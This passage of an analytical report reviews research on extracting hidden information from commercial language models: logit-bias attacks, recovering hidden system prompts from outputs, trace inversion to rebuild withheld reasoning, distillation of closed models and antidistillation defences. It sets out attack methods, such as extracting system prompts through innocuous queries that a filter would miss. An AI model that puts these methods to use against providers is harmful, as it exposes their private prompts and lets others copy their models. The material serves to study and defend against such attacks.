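The attack was still possible after the restriction, but it took more queries. An attacker who has logit bias but no logprobs can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token. The bias at which this happens equals the gap between that token's logit and the top token's. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query before. Finlayson and colleagues add that the first attacker's work reduces the number of calls later attackers need. They estimate that getting a complete list of probabilities from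 a model like gpt-3.5-turbo takes 25,000 calls with logprobs, but only 800 after someone has mapped the model's possible outputs. The person who made the map could publish it for others to use.

Removing logit bias is a stronger defence, because Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full set of token probabilities without it. An attacker can still estimate the probabilities of common tokens by repeating the same request many times, but a token with a one-in-a-million chance will hardly ever appear. Customers who use logit bias for legitimate control of the text would lose the feature.

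### Recovering hidden prompts

Developers who build apps on a language model usually put a system prompt, which gives the assistant rules or a persona, before the user's text. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that the probabilities for a single next token can be enough to reconstruct a hidden prompt like this. The researchers ran over 2 million prompts through Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, and trained a smaller model to predict each prompt from the probabilities Llama-2 gave to the 32,000 possible next tokens.

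This smaller model reproduced 27% of unseen prompts word for word. When it made mistakes, it often kept the form of the prompt but changed the names, so a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* came back as one about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. Exact matches fell to between 6% and 11% on two collections of prompts unlike the training set. Accuracy also dropped on larger Llama-2 models, and a score for shared words fell from 78 to 53 on the 70B version. The method needed almost the full list of probabilities, and a version trained on single text responses recovered no prompt exactly.

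Morris and colleagues concluded that a provider could protect its prompts by returning only text and always choosing the most likely token. Six months later, Collin Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, recovered prompts from text alone by using 64 responses instead of one. They reproduced 21% of prompts exactly from the chat version of Llama-2 7B and 41% from the base version. To extract system prompts, they sent four ordinary requests, including one asking the assistant to describe itself in 16 short sentences. A filter for suspicious requests wouldn't catch these. Always choosing the most likely token probably wouldn't stop the extraction either, since different questions bring out different parts of the prompt.

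The paper's main measure of success, a similarity score based on meaning, makes the results look better than the exact matches do. The method scored 96.7 out of 100, but a set of adversarial requests that recovered no prompt exactly still averaged 85.8. A prompt with the same meaning is enough for someone who wants to clone an app, but someone looking for a password in the prompt needs the exact wording.

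Later methods extract more from the same outputs. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) uses probabilities from several successive tokens. It can compress these without loss because the outputs have only as many independent dimensions as the model's width, the same property that exposed W. *PTP* (2026) works from text and trains a model to write the prompt backwards, starting with its last token. Its stated goal is to find a prompt that could have produced the response, which need not be the original prompt.

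### Why these methods stop short of the trace

The output weights and the system prompt stay the same across queries, so an attacker can keep collecting evidence about them, but cannot do this for a single trace. A trace also leaves the attacker with less visible text relative to what is hidden. In the experiments on the chat version of Llama-2, 64 responses supplied up to 4,096 visible tokens about a prompt of at most 64 tokens, whereas a trace is usually several times as long as the text the customer sees. Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models in a similar way to write substitute traces.

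The logit attack exposes the final hidden state for a particular query, though in altered coordinates. Someone who holds W·G and the query's complete list of logits can solve for G⁻¹h, where h is the hidden state. In the toy model, query 3 comes out as (−1, 1), which means its hidden state is query 2's minus query 1's. This state is only the output of the layers below, and an attacker cannot work backwards through those layers without their weights.

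Complete logits for the answer might still reveal something about the trace, which is part of the model's input when it writes the answer, as a system prompt is. Morris and colleagues found that replacing one word with a synonym slightly changed the probabilities many words later. In principle, an attacker could treat the trace as a long hidden prompt and try to recover it from the logits. Their experiments used prompts of at most 64 tokens, so their success rates are weak evidence about a trace of several thousand, but the possibility is a good reason for providers to withhold the complete logits of reasoning models.

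### Which services still return token probabilities

By October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered logprobs, and only for a few models, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), a paper on using logprobs to identify which model produced an output. The guide to a third-party tool that passes requests to OpenAI, *openai chat completions*, lists logprobs and logit bias among the settings that reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5.2 reject.

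The policy varies by model. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that GPT-5.4 returned logprobs for the top 20 tokens, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's official reference page *Create chat completion* warns that support for settings can differ by model, "particularly for newer reasoning models".

Twenty logprobs per token are not enough for the rank attack as Carlini and colleagues ran it. The attack compares the same few thousand tokens across many prompts, and without logit bias a customer cannot choose which tokens appear in the list. Short lists can still reveal information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes simple classifiers that used the top 20 logits to predict details of the input that the query had not asked about. They did better than chance with as few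 as 100 training examples, though this is far from recovering the input itself.

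## Can hidden reasoning be rebuilt from answers and summaries?

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, proposes trace inversion, which trains a model to write a plausible reasoning trace from a query, an answer and, if the provider shows one, a summary. Student models trained on these traces get better at mathematics in some settings. But the traces are guesses that fit the answer, and much of the improvement can come from the open model used to train the trace-writing model rather than from the hidden model.

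### How trace inversion works

Only the provider has the hidden model's traces, so the copier starts with a surrogate, an open model whose traces are visible. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as a strong surrogate and R1-Distill, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, as a weak one. The surrogate answers a large set of questions, and another model summarises each trace. The researchers told this second model to write three to six first-person paragraphs with headings, to imitate GPT-5 mini's summaries.

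The inversion model, which they built on the open model Qwen from Alibaba, then learns to turn each question x, summary s and answer y back into the surrogate's trace t. Training minimises the average of

−ln p(t | x, s, y),

where p is the probability the inversion model gives to that trace. The logarithm splits into a sum over tokens. A token the model expected with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

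Next, the copier sends questions to the hidden model, saves the answers and summaries, and has the inversion model write a trace for each question. Finally, the copier takes an existing model, the student, and trains it further (fine-tunes it) on the questions, synthetic traces and answers. The main experiments used 10,000 queries, which cost about $70 with GPT-5 mini, the hidden model in the first version of the paper.

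The hidden model appears nowhere in the training formula, so even a perfectly trained inversion model would write the reasoning that the surrogate probably used to reach the answer. This matches the hidden trace only as far as the two models reason alike. In the earlier example of 36 + 59, if the surrogate always carries digits, the inversion model will describe carrying when given the answer "95", even if the hidden model rounded 59 up to 60. A summary that mentions rounding could correct this, but only for the steps it mentions.

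One example in the paper shows how convincing a synthetic trace can be. A platoon has 2 soldiers left over when split into brigades of either 7 or 12, and the problem is to find how many soldiers must join so that neither split leaves anyone over. The least common multiple of 7 and 12 is 84, so the answer is 84 − 2 = 82. The synthetic trace reaches this answer, but it also tests platoons of 2, 86 and 170 soldiers, none of which appear in the answer or the summary. For the platoon of 86, it computes 84 − 86 = −2 and then corrects the mistake. A reasoning model might well make that mistake, but nothing the inversion model received indicates that this one did.

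### What word overlap measures

To score the synthetic traces against originals, Zhang and colleagues used R1 as the hidden model. Its real traces averaged 6,131 tokens.

| How the trace was made | Average length | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only, with summary | 979 | 35.4 | 17.6 |
| Weak surrogate, with summary | 4,972 | 52.8 | 24.8 |
| Weak surrogate, no summary | 5,434 | 49.0 | 21.7 |
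| R1 as its own surrogate, with summary | 5,767 | 58.0 | 29.0 |
| R1 as its own surrogate, no summary | 6,021 | 57.1 | 28.0 |

Token F1, in its usual form, is twice the number of tokens two texts share, divided by their combined length, regardless of order. Two traces can therefore get a middling score even when they use different methods, as in the multiplication example from the start of the report. Suppose the real trace is "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408" and the substitute is "17 × 25 = 425, minus 17 is 408". Leaving out the commas, the texts have 12 and 9 tokens and share five (two 17s, a multiplication sign, an equals sign and 408), so the score is 10/21, or 48%.

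ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The weak surrogate's traces score less than half as high on ROUGE-L as on token F1. This gap would be expected if predictable words are easy to guess and the choice and order of steps are not, but any fluent R1-style text about the same problem should show it too.

The experiment made it easy for the synthetic traces to resemble R1's. R1-Distill learned to reason from R1's outputs, so an inversion model trained on its outputs indirectly learns R1's style. The summary is the only input that describes the hidden trace directly, but adding it raised token F1 by just 3.8 points with the weak surrogate and 0.9 with R1. Most of the overlap must therefore come from the question, the answer and the shared style.

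The table compares the inversion model with prompting, which was bound to score lower because its texts were a sixth as long. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two traces that R1 writes for the same question. If those also scored about 53, the inversion model would be doing no better than running R1 again.

Zhang and colleagues accept that, for closed models, they cannot tell whether their reconstructed traces match the real ones. The style, at least, may be wrong. The GPT-5.5 trace that Willison quoted consisted of clipped notes ("Need create components"), while an inversion model trained on R1 or its relatives opens with "Okay, let's try to figure out this problem." These examples come from different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

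### How much came from the surrogate?

In the revised paper, the hidden model is GPT-5.4 mini. The student is Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and JEEBench draws on the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges.

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| Weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |
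| Inverted traces, weak surrogate | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Inverted traces, R1 as surrogate | 76.0% | 43.7% |

With the weak surrogate, the student trained on inverted traces scored 10.0 points higher on MATH500 and 11.9 higher on JEEBench than the student trained on the surrogate's own traces. Both students learned from text in the weak surrogate's style, so the difference is good evidence that GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries contributed something. However, training on the surrogate's own traces had lowered the student's scores, and inversion improved on the original student by 2.0 and 3.3 points. The MATH500 gain is ten questions, about as much as scores on a test of that size vary by chance.

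With R1 as the surrogate, the student improves much more, by 15.4 points on JEEBench. But training on R1's own traces gives the same score without any queries to GPT-5.4 mini. On MATH500, inversion beats that baseline by 3.8 points, but the gap is hard to interpret because the baseline fell from 79.8% in the first version of the paper to 72.2% in the revision, even though it involves no GPT model.

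In the first version, where GPT-5 mini was the hidden model, inversion with R1 did slightly worse than R1's traces alone, reaching 77.6% against 79.8% on MATH500 and 42.3% against 44.8% on JEEBench. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that there was little to gain from GPT-5 mini's reasoning, because R1 was already about as good at MATH500 (91.6% against 92.0%) and better at JEEBench. They expect inversion to help more when the hidden model is much better than any available surrogate. These experiments don't test that case, which is the one a provider of a leading model worries about.

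More queries also helped. In the first version, going from 5,000 to 15,000 queries raised the student's score from 67.0% to 80.8% on MATH500 and from 38.8% to 47.3% on JEEBench. But each extra query also gave the student another R1-style trace to learn from, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5 mini and how much from R1. Separating the two would require comparison with a student trained on an equally large set of R1's own traces.

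Raw summaries were poor training data. The student scored 58.0% and 21.5% after fine-tuning on GPT-5 mini's answers alone, and 56.8% and 11.7% when the summaries were added. Both results are well below the student's scores before fine-tuning. Inversion clearly made the same visible text more useful for training, regardless of where the added steps came from.

The runs against R1 measure more directly what summaries contribute. In the paper's first version, the student trained with the weak surrogate scored 71.8% on MATH500 and 36.3% on JEEBench with summaries, and 66.4% and 29.7% without them, a difference of five to seven points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that withholding summaries doesn't prevent a copier from stealing the skill. With the weak surrogate, the student without summaries did outscore one trained on bare answers (61.0% and 21.6%), but it ended below its starting point on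 MATH500 and only 1.4 points above it on JEEBench. The much better no-summary scores in the paper come from using R1 as the surrogate for R1, in which case the copier already has the traces.

Inversion did little to improve programming scores. In the first version's runs against R1, with the weak surrogate and summaries, Qwen rose from 28.9% to 30.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. A second student, a Llama model, fell from 13.1% to 8.8%. The next table gives the scores with GPT-5 mini as the hidden model.

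| What the student trained on | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.9% | 13.1% |
| Answers only | 17.5% | 6.3% |
| Answers and summaries | 12.4% | 0.4% |
| Weak surrogate's own traces | 22.9% | 9.1% |
| Inverted traces, weak surrogate | 25.6% | 10.2% |
| R1's own traces | 33.2% | 10.4% |
| Inverted traces, R1 as surrogate | 28.9% | 6.5% |

Neither student improved at coding after training on any of the traces inverted from GPT-5 mini's output. Poor reconstruction can't fully explain this, because R1's real traces also made Llama worse at coding. Zhang and colleagues suspect that long, mathematical traces in R1's style displace coding habits the student already had.

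### Swapping the answers

If a model's answer carries information about the particular trace behind it, a trace reconstructed from that answer should resemble the real one more than a trace reconstructed from another model's answer does. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on open models.

For each question and visible response, they pair the real trace with a synthetic one that another model wrote for the same response, and train their inversion model to favour the real one. The loss for a pair is −ln σ(β(a − b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and β is 0.1. Here a is how much training has raised the log-probability of the real trace, and b is the same for the synthetic trace. At the start a and b are both zero and the loss is 0.69. When a exceeds b by 20, the loss falls to 0.13. The ordinary inversion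 objective only rewards the model for assigning high probability to real traces, while this one also penalises it for raising the probability of a synthetic trace that fits the same answer.

In the test, two models solve the same MATH-500 problem and reach the same final answer, but their visible responses explain it differently. The inversion model reconstructs a reasoning trace from each response. A judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compares both reconstructions with one model's real trace and picks the closer match. If responses contained no information about their own traces, the judge would pick the reconstruction from that model's response half the time.

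It won between 57% and 65% of the time for the four model families in the inversion model's training data (DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen), with ties counted as half a win. For MiMo, which was not in that data, it won 61% of the time. With a second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, the win rate was 55% to 58%, and the two judges agreed in 70% of cases.

So a response reveals a little about the reasoning behind it beyond the final answer, but that information may be superficial. The judges considered phrasing and notation as well as strategy and the order of steps. Because phrasing and notation appear in the response, a reconstruction could win by copying them even if it got the strategy and order of steps wrong. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the cue responsible, and they warn that a better-performing student model does not prove that the hidden reasoning was recovered.

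They also re-ran trace inversion without summaries, using a smaller inversion model and a student model with 1.5 billion weights. With responses from DeepSeek, training raised the student's score only from 27.2% to 28.5% on the school-level maths test GSM8K and from 15.0% to 17.0% on MATH-500. Training on traces from their own method raised the scores to 57.9% and 33.2%. The weak result for trace inversion suggests that it depends heavily on the set-up, though the re-run left out the summaries that had helped in the original.

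With MiMo as the hidden model, the student reached 49.6% on GSM8K and 22.6% on MATH-500. Students trained on responses and real traces from Kimi, one of the surrogates, reached 56.9% and 27.2%. A copier interested only in mathematics would have done better to ignore MiMo and train on the open Kimi traces it already had.

### Same answers, different reasoning

In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) aimed to write new reasoning for a strong model's answers in the style of the student's own model family, on the theory that a student learns more easily from a familiar style. Wang did not try to imitate the hidden model's reasoning.

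Because the student was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the reasoning generator was trained on 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger model from the same family. A second model, the critic, was trained to distinguish genuine Qwen traces from generated ones. The two were then trained against each other for five rounds. In each round, generated traces that the critic mistook for genuine were used to train the critic, and those it correctly identified were used to train the generator. Neither model had seen any text from Claude or GPT at that stage.

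An independent judge, GPT-6.1-SOL, rated how likely each trace was to be genuine. Real Qwen traces averaged 0.66. The generator's traces averaged 0.54 before it was trained against the critic and 0.68 afterward, or 0.82 when the critic picked the best of four attempts. Because generated traces can score higher than real ones, this kind of rating can't measure how well the hidden reasoning was recovered.

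Wang then trained students on 5,000 examples from coding sessions and scored them on two sets of programming tasks.

| Reasoning | Answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.63% | 52.38% |
| TraceForge | Fable 5 | 68.29% | 59.52% |
| Trace inversion | GPT-6.1-SOL | 3.66% | 6.61% |
| TraceForge | GPT-6.1-SOL | 59.15% | 60.05% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 46.95% | 24.60% |

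The first two rows use the same questions and the same Fable 5 answers and differ only in the reasoning. The student trained on invented reasoning scored higher on both tests. Its 3.7-point lead on HumanEval+ is weak evidence, because it amounts to six of the test's 164 problems and Wang ran each condition once. The score of the student trained on Fable 5's reasoning varied by much more than that during training, from 66.46% partway through to 33.54% later and 64.63% at the end. The lead on MBPP+ is larger and held at all five checkpoints.

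The first row may contain summaries of Fable 5's reasoning, although Wang calls it the real reasoning. Wang took it from a public collection of coding sessions, and logs of ordinary sessions would normally contain whatever the API returned. Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's API has returned summaries in place of raw reasoning. If the row does contain summaries, the invented traces were compared with something much easier to beat than Fable 5's real reasoning.

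The rows with GPT-6.1-SOL's answers differ only in the source of the reasoning, and their scores are more than 50 points apart. The student trained on inverted traces had peaked earlier in training, at 21.95% and 42.59%, before it began to loop and repeat itself. Wang read the inverted traces and found generic numbered steps that often restated the answer without deriving it. Zhang and colleagues had already reported weak coding results, so a poor score was likely, but the collapse to 3.66% may be partly due to the particular set-up. Wang offers TraceForge's traces through a data service and so has a stake in the result.

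The Fable 5 answers seem to have mattered as well as the style. Training on Qwen3.8-Max's own reasoning and answers, in the same family style, produced a student 21 and 35 points worse. Because that comparison changed both the answers and the traces, it can't separate their effects. The generator could also see a lot of material from the coding sessions, including code, tool calls and up to 256,000 tokens of earlier context. Writing reasoning to fit finished code is a different task from explaining a bare answer like "408".

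### Working backwards with no hidden model

A plausible trace doesn't even require that a real one ever existed. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, made up the thinking behind finished pieces of writing, including stories from an internet forum and classic books from Project Gutenberg. Their method, REER, searches for the trace z that makes a known good text y least surprising to a language model, given the request x:

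z* = arg min PPL(y | x, z).

Perplexity (PPL) measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A model that gives every token of a text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4 on that text. A good plan should lower the perplexity. For a story with a twist, a note such as "reveal at the end that the narrator is the thief" would make the last page easier to predict.

The search starts from a rough plan written by a model. For each segment in turn, the model proposes more detailed versions, and the search keeps whichever gives the finished text the lowest perplexity. The original segment stays among the candidates, so perplexity can't rise. The model is instructed not to copy the finished text into the plan, which would be the simplest way to make the text predictable. It is also told to use phrases such as "Hmm... maybe I can..." so that the result sounds like thought.

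The researchers made 20,000 traces this way and mixed them with public reasoning data to train DeepWriter-8B. The model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on writing benchmarks, without copying the reasoning of either. For texts by human writers such as Charles Dickens, there was no original reasoning trace to recover.

Using the same search for low perplexity on a hidden model's answers would tend to leave out abandoned approaches, which are common in real traces but often don't make the final answer more predictable. Even a perfect search would return the reasoning that best explains the answer, which may not be the reasoning that produced it.

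### A correct trace can still be the wrong kind

A model that sees the answer before writing its reasoning trace tends to argue towards that answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having Qwen3-8B solve the same 935 problems twice, first with only the problem, then with the correct answer as well and an instruction to write reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only traces that ended correctly.

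The final result appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 27% of traces written without the answer and 47% of traces written with the answer visible. Both sets would have passed a check for correct answers, but training Qwen3-8B on its own traces from the first set left its MATH-500 score at 95.1%, while training it on the second set lowered it to 78.9%.

The instruction caused most of the drop in the score. When Lee and colleagues left the answer visible but told the model to derive the result first, the score recovered to 90.7%, and the best of their neutral instructions gave 94.3%. A reconstruction can therefore succeed even when the model sees the answer. An inversion model may avoid the worst of the problem because it is trained on genuine traces, which the surrogate wrote before it knew the answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought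 Generation* (2026) addresses the same problem by having the model outline the reasoning first, to reduce the influence of the answer's details.

Some systems rely on prompting alone. In *RECAST*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) have an ordinary model write a first-person solution from a question and the hidden model's answer, then remove signs of how it was made. They say they neither need nor claim exact recovery. By default, a trace must be at least about as long as the visible answer, which can be much shorter than the hidden reasoning. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used 9,949 tokens and returned only a final answer.

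In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, to expand the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, likewise without using a trained inversion model. They wanted the expanded traces to be useful for later training, whether or not they were faithful to the hidden reasoning.

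### Which kind of leak each result shows

| Result | Exact recovery | Content leakage | Capability transfer | Metadata leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace inversion against R1 | No, only partial word overlap | Not shown | Some, in mathematics, mainly with summaries | Not shown |
| Trace inversion against GPT-5.4 mini | Cannot be checked | Not shown | Small with the weak surrogate; with R1, mostly R1's | Not shown |
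| Swapped answers | No | A faint signal about approach or style | Not what it tests | Not shown |
| TraceForge | Not attempted | Not shown | Yes, in coding, from one run per condition | Not shown |
| REER | Nothing to recover | None | None from a hidden model | None |

The swap test comes closest to showing content leakage, but an outsider still can't rely on it for facts about the hidden reasoning. In the phone number example, an inversion model would receive "17 × 24" and "408" and write some arithmetic. Unless the answer or summary mentioned 555-0142, the model couldn't recover it, and any phone number it produced would be made up.

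The synthetic traces average 4,972 tokens, not far from R1's 6,131, but this isn't evidence of metadata leakage. An inversion model learns how long to write from its surrogate, and a similar average doesn't show that it can tell a query that took 2,000 hidden tokens from one that took 20,000. Customers can see that difference directly in the token count on their bill.

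## How much does a copier lose without the exact trace?

A student model trained on summaries is weaker than one trained on exact traces, by two to nine percentage points in the comparisons with published scores. Training on answers alone usually weakens the student further, unless the copier can check answers automatically and let the student practise. A provider could also alter the traces it shows to make them hard to learn from, but a student that picks its training examples well recovers more than half of the lost performance.

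### Exact traces against summaries

Anthropic trained some student models on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and others on summarised traces. It tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, where automated tests check whether the model's code changes work. Students trained on full traces scored 80.4%, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, which the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn published about the company's October 2026 announcement.

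The gap is 43 tasks, more than luck in the choice of tasks would normally produce. Opus 4.8 scores 88.6%, according to its system card, as cited in Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*. If the test conditions were similar, a student trained on full traces came within about 8 points of its teacher, and one trained on summaries came within about 17.

The paper gives no score for the student before this training, or for a student trained on answers alone. How well summaries replace full traces depends on that starting score. If the student began at 70%, summaries added 1.8 points and full traces added 10.4, so summaries were a poor substitute. If it began at 40%, summaries added 31.8 points and full traces added 40.4, so summaries gave almost four-fifths of the benefit.

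OpenAI ran a similar comparison and cited it in a November 2026 post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, to argue that exact traces need protection for the sake of cyber security. O'Shei (2026) describes the design in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. The students learned coding and defensive security work, first by fine-tuning on the teacher's material and then through a light round of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Students with exact traces did better than students with high-level summaries. O'Shei reports no scores, but the result adds to Anthropic's because the advantage persisted after at least some reinforcement learning.

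Both companies have an interest in this conclusion, because they already withhold traces and the finding gives customers a reason to accept that. Anthropic also supports American export controls on AI chips, and its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that copying by Chinese labs undermines them. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), the company shares the Frontier Model Forum's worry about copies that lack safeguards. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, ties the companies' concern to competition between the United States and China.

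Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away copiers whose traffic ran to trillions of tokens. That suggests the company believes its outputs are valuable to rivals, though a company that only wanted to protect its lead would do the same. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation an industry-standard technique and its use on closed APIs a long-standing grey area. Its author helps develop the open Olmo models, which learned partly from closed models.

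An independent study with open models, *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026), points the same way. The researchers collected about 283,000 traces from Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, all ending in a correct answer. Two other models each shortened the traces while keeping the essential steps, one to 14% of their original length on average and the other to 9%. The researchers then trained student models on the raw traces, the short versions, or the answers alone. The table gives the students' scores across a mix of mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge. The ranges cover the results from the two rewriting models.

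| Student | Raw traces | Compressed traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights | 86.2% | 81.5–83.0% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 65.7% | 62.0–62.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion weights | 52.8% | 50.0–50.6% | 39.0% |

Raw traces also outperformed compressed traces in every other combination of teacher, student and training method. The largest gap was 8.5 points, for the Llama student with a different teacher.

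These compressed traces are a smaller fraction of the original length than the summaries OpenAI sells with GPT-5.4 mini, which are about a quarter as long as the trace. But Griot and colleagues asked for the essential steps to be kept, while a provider can tell its summarising model to leave them out. Most of the test questions are multiple choice, and a student model can often pick the right letter from knowledge it already has. Training on answers alone would probably work less well for software tasks.

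The researchers also cut off raw traces at the length of the compressed versions, leaving only the opening tenth. The 0.8-billion-weight student and the Llama student usually did much worse with these than with a condensed version of the whole trace, while the 9-billion-weight student did about equally well with either. The smaller students' results differ from those of the earlier experiments with finite automata, in which the first few steps provided most of the benefit.

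### What the longer text teaches

Suppose an online shop shows some delivery dates a day late, and the teacher fixes this by changing one line of code that handles time zones. The trace behind that line might begin by reproducing the fault with an order placed at 23:30. Before opening any file, the teacher searches for every place where the program reads a date. It tries a fix, runs the tests, finds that invoices now have the wrong date, and moves the fix elsewhere. A student that sees only the changed line learns what one repair looks like, but not what the trace would teach it about narrowing down a fault, choosing the next tool, deciding when to check and recovering from a mistake.

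Some of the model's intermediate work is visible even when the trace is hidden. If the model works with tools on the customer's computer, the customer sees each search and test run, but not why the model chose them or which other options it rejected.

The results from Griot and colleagues suggest that this deliberation is worth learning. Compression removed the most from long traces on hard questions, which contained more hesitation and checking, and students trained on the compressed traces always scored lower than those trained on the raw ones. But the students trained on raw traces also wrote 3 to 19 times as much before answering, so part of their advantage may come from having more room to work. A student trained on summaries might learn to use that room through practice.

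Training on bare answers can also teach a student model to skip the working. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions and answers alone, and it scored 3.4% on GSM8K. When they added the reasoning text returned by GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the same model scored between 52% and 55%. The gain was much smaller on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the score rose from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

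The student scored under 1% on GSM8K before training. A score that low on school arithmetic probably means it often failed to give an answer in the expected form, so the 50-point gain may come as much from learning to set out a solution as from new mathematical skill. The gain still shows that the reasoning text these companies return, although it is not the raw trace, can be far better training material than the answer alone.

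### Practice with an answer key

A copier can use the teacher's answers to grade the student's own attempts, instead of training the student on the answers alone. For programming tasks, it may not even need the teacher's answers, because automated tests can grade the attempts.

If the student already solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 16 attempts, that chance is 56% when p is 5% and 1.6% when p is 0.1%. Training the student on traces or summaries first can help by raising p. If this raises p from 0.1% to 5%, the average number of attempts per success falls from 1,000 to 20.

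Further reinforcement learning can raise a model's score by about as much as the gap between traces and summaries. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding company Cognition gave more of this training to a version of Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot that had already had a lot of it. The new model scored 81.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, while Kimi K2.7 Code scored 72.7%. The 8.8-point difference is close to the 8.6 points in Anthropic's comparison, although the test is different and Cognition has an interest in the result because it sells the new model.

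A copier can also use a model's visible answers to support reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards. It says copiers also use Claude to generate tens of thousands of new tasks for student models to practise on. The labs it accuses still tried to get Claude's reasoning, which suggests that they thought it was worth having. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. These claims all come from Anthropic, the company making the accusation.

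Practice is an inefficient way to learn because a long attempt may receive only one score at the end. Lu (2025) argues in *On-Policy Distillation* that feedback on each step of the student's own attempt uses computing power much more efficiently. This feedback comes from the teacher's token probabilities, which closed reasoning models mostly withhold.

Javaheri and colleagues conclude in their paper's title that distillation defences "easily break" after reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's students still showed a gap after a light round of reinforcement learning. O’Shei doesn't say how much training that was, so it's unclear whether a longer round would have closed the gap.

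### Traces that are hard to learn from

A provider could show a trace that people can read but student models learn little from, instead of hiding the trace entirely. Customers would then regain some ability to check the work.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this by changing how the teacher picks each token. The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model, the proxy, as a stand-in. It calculates which slight change to the proxy's weights would make the proxy worse at a task such as mathematics, and saves a second copy with that change. As the teacher writes, both copies rate every possible next token. If the worsened copy likes a token more than the original does, training on that token would tend to make a student worse. The teacher therefore favours such tokens by choosing according to the score

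log p_T / τ + λ × (log p_worse − log p_proxy) / ε,

where each p is the probability that a model gives to the token, with p_T for the teacher. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is, ε is the size of the change to the proxy, and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose the teacher would write "340" with probability 60% and "maybe" with probability 40%, and τ is 1. If the second term is −1 for "340" and +0.5 for "maybe", the probability of "340" falls to 25% and that of "maybe" rises to 75%. Both tokens were already plausible, so the teacher can often still reach the right answer.

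Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight version of R1-Distill as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. The teacher could keep an accuracy of 70% while writing traces that made the student worse than it was before training. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only once the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%.

At a milder setting, the teacher stayed at 80% and the student fell from 62% to about 45%, according to a talk also titled *Antidistillation Sampling*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Most of the altered traces looked reasonable, but some contained oddities such as computer protocol codes in a word problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that people could get around the defence.

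Oddities like these make the defence easier to detect. Hartman, Choraria and Jayaraman (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, point out that a copier can filter out suspicious traces or request new ones. They propose altering the sentences that most influence the answer, while limiting how detectable the changes are, and report that this still hindered students from several model families. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes antidistillation traces that switch to another language partway through an English question, and argues that a defence therefore can't be judged by the teacher's accuracy alone.

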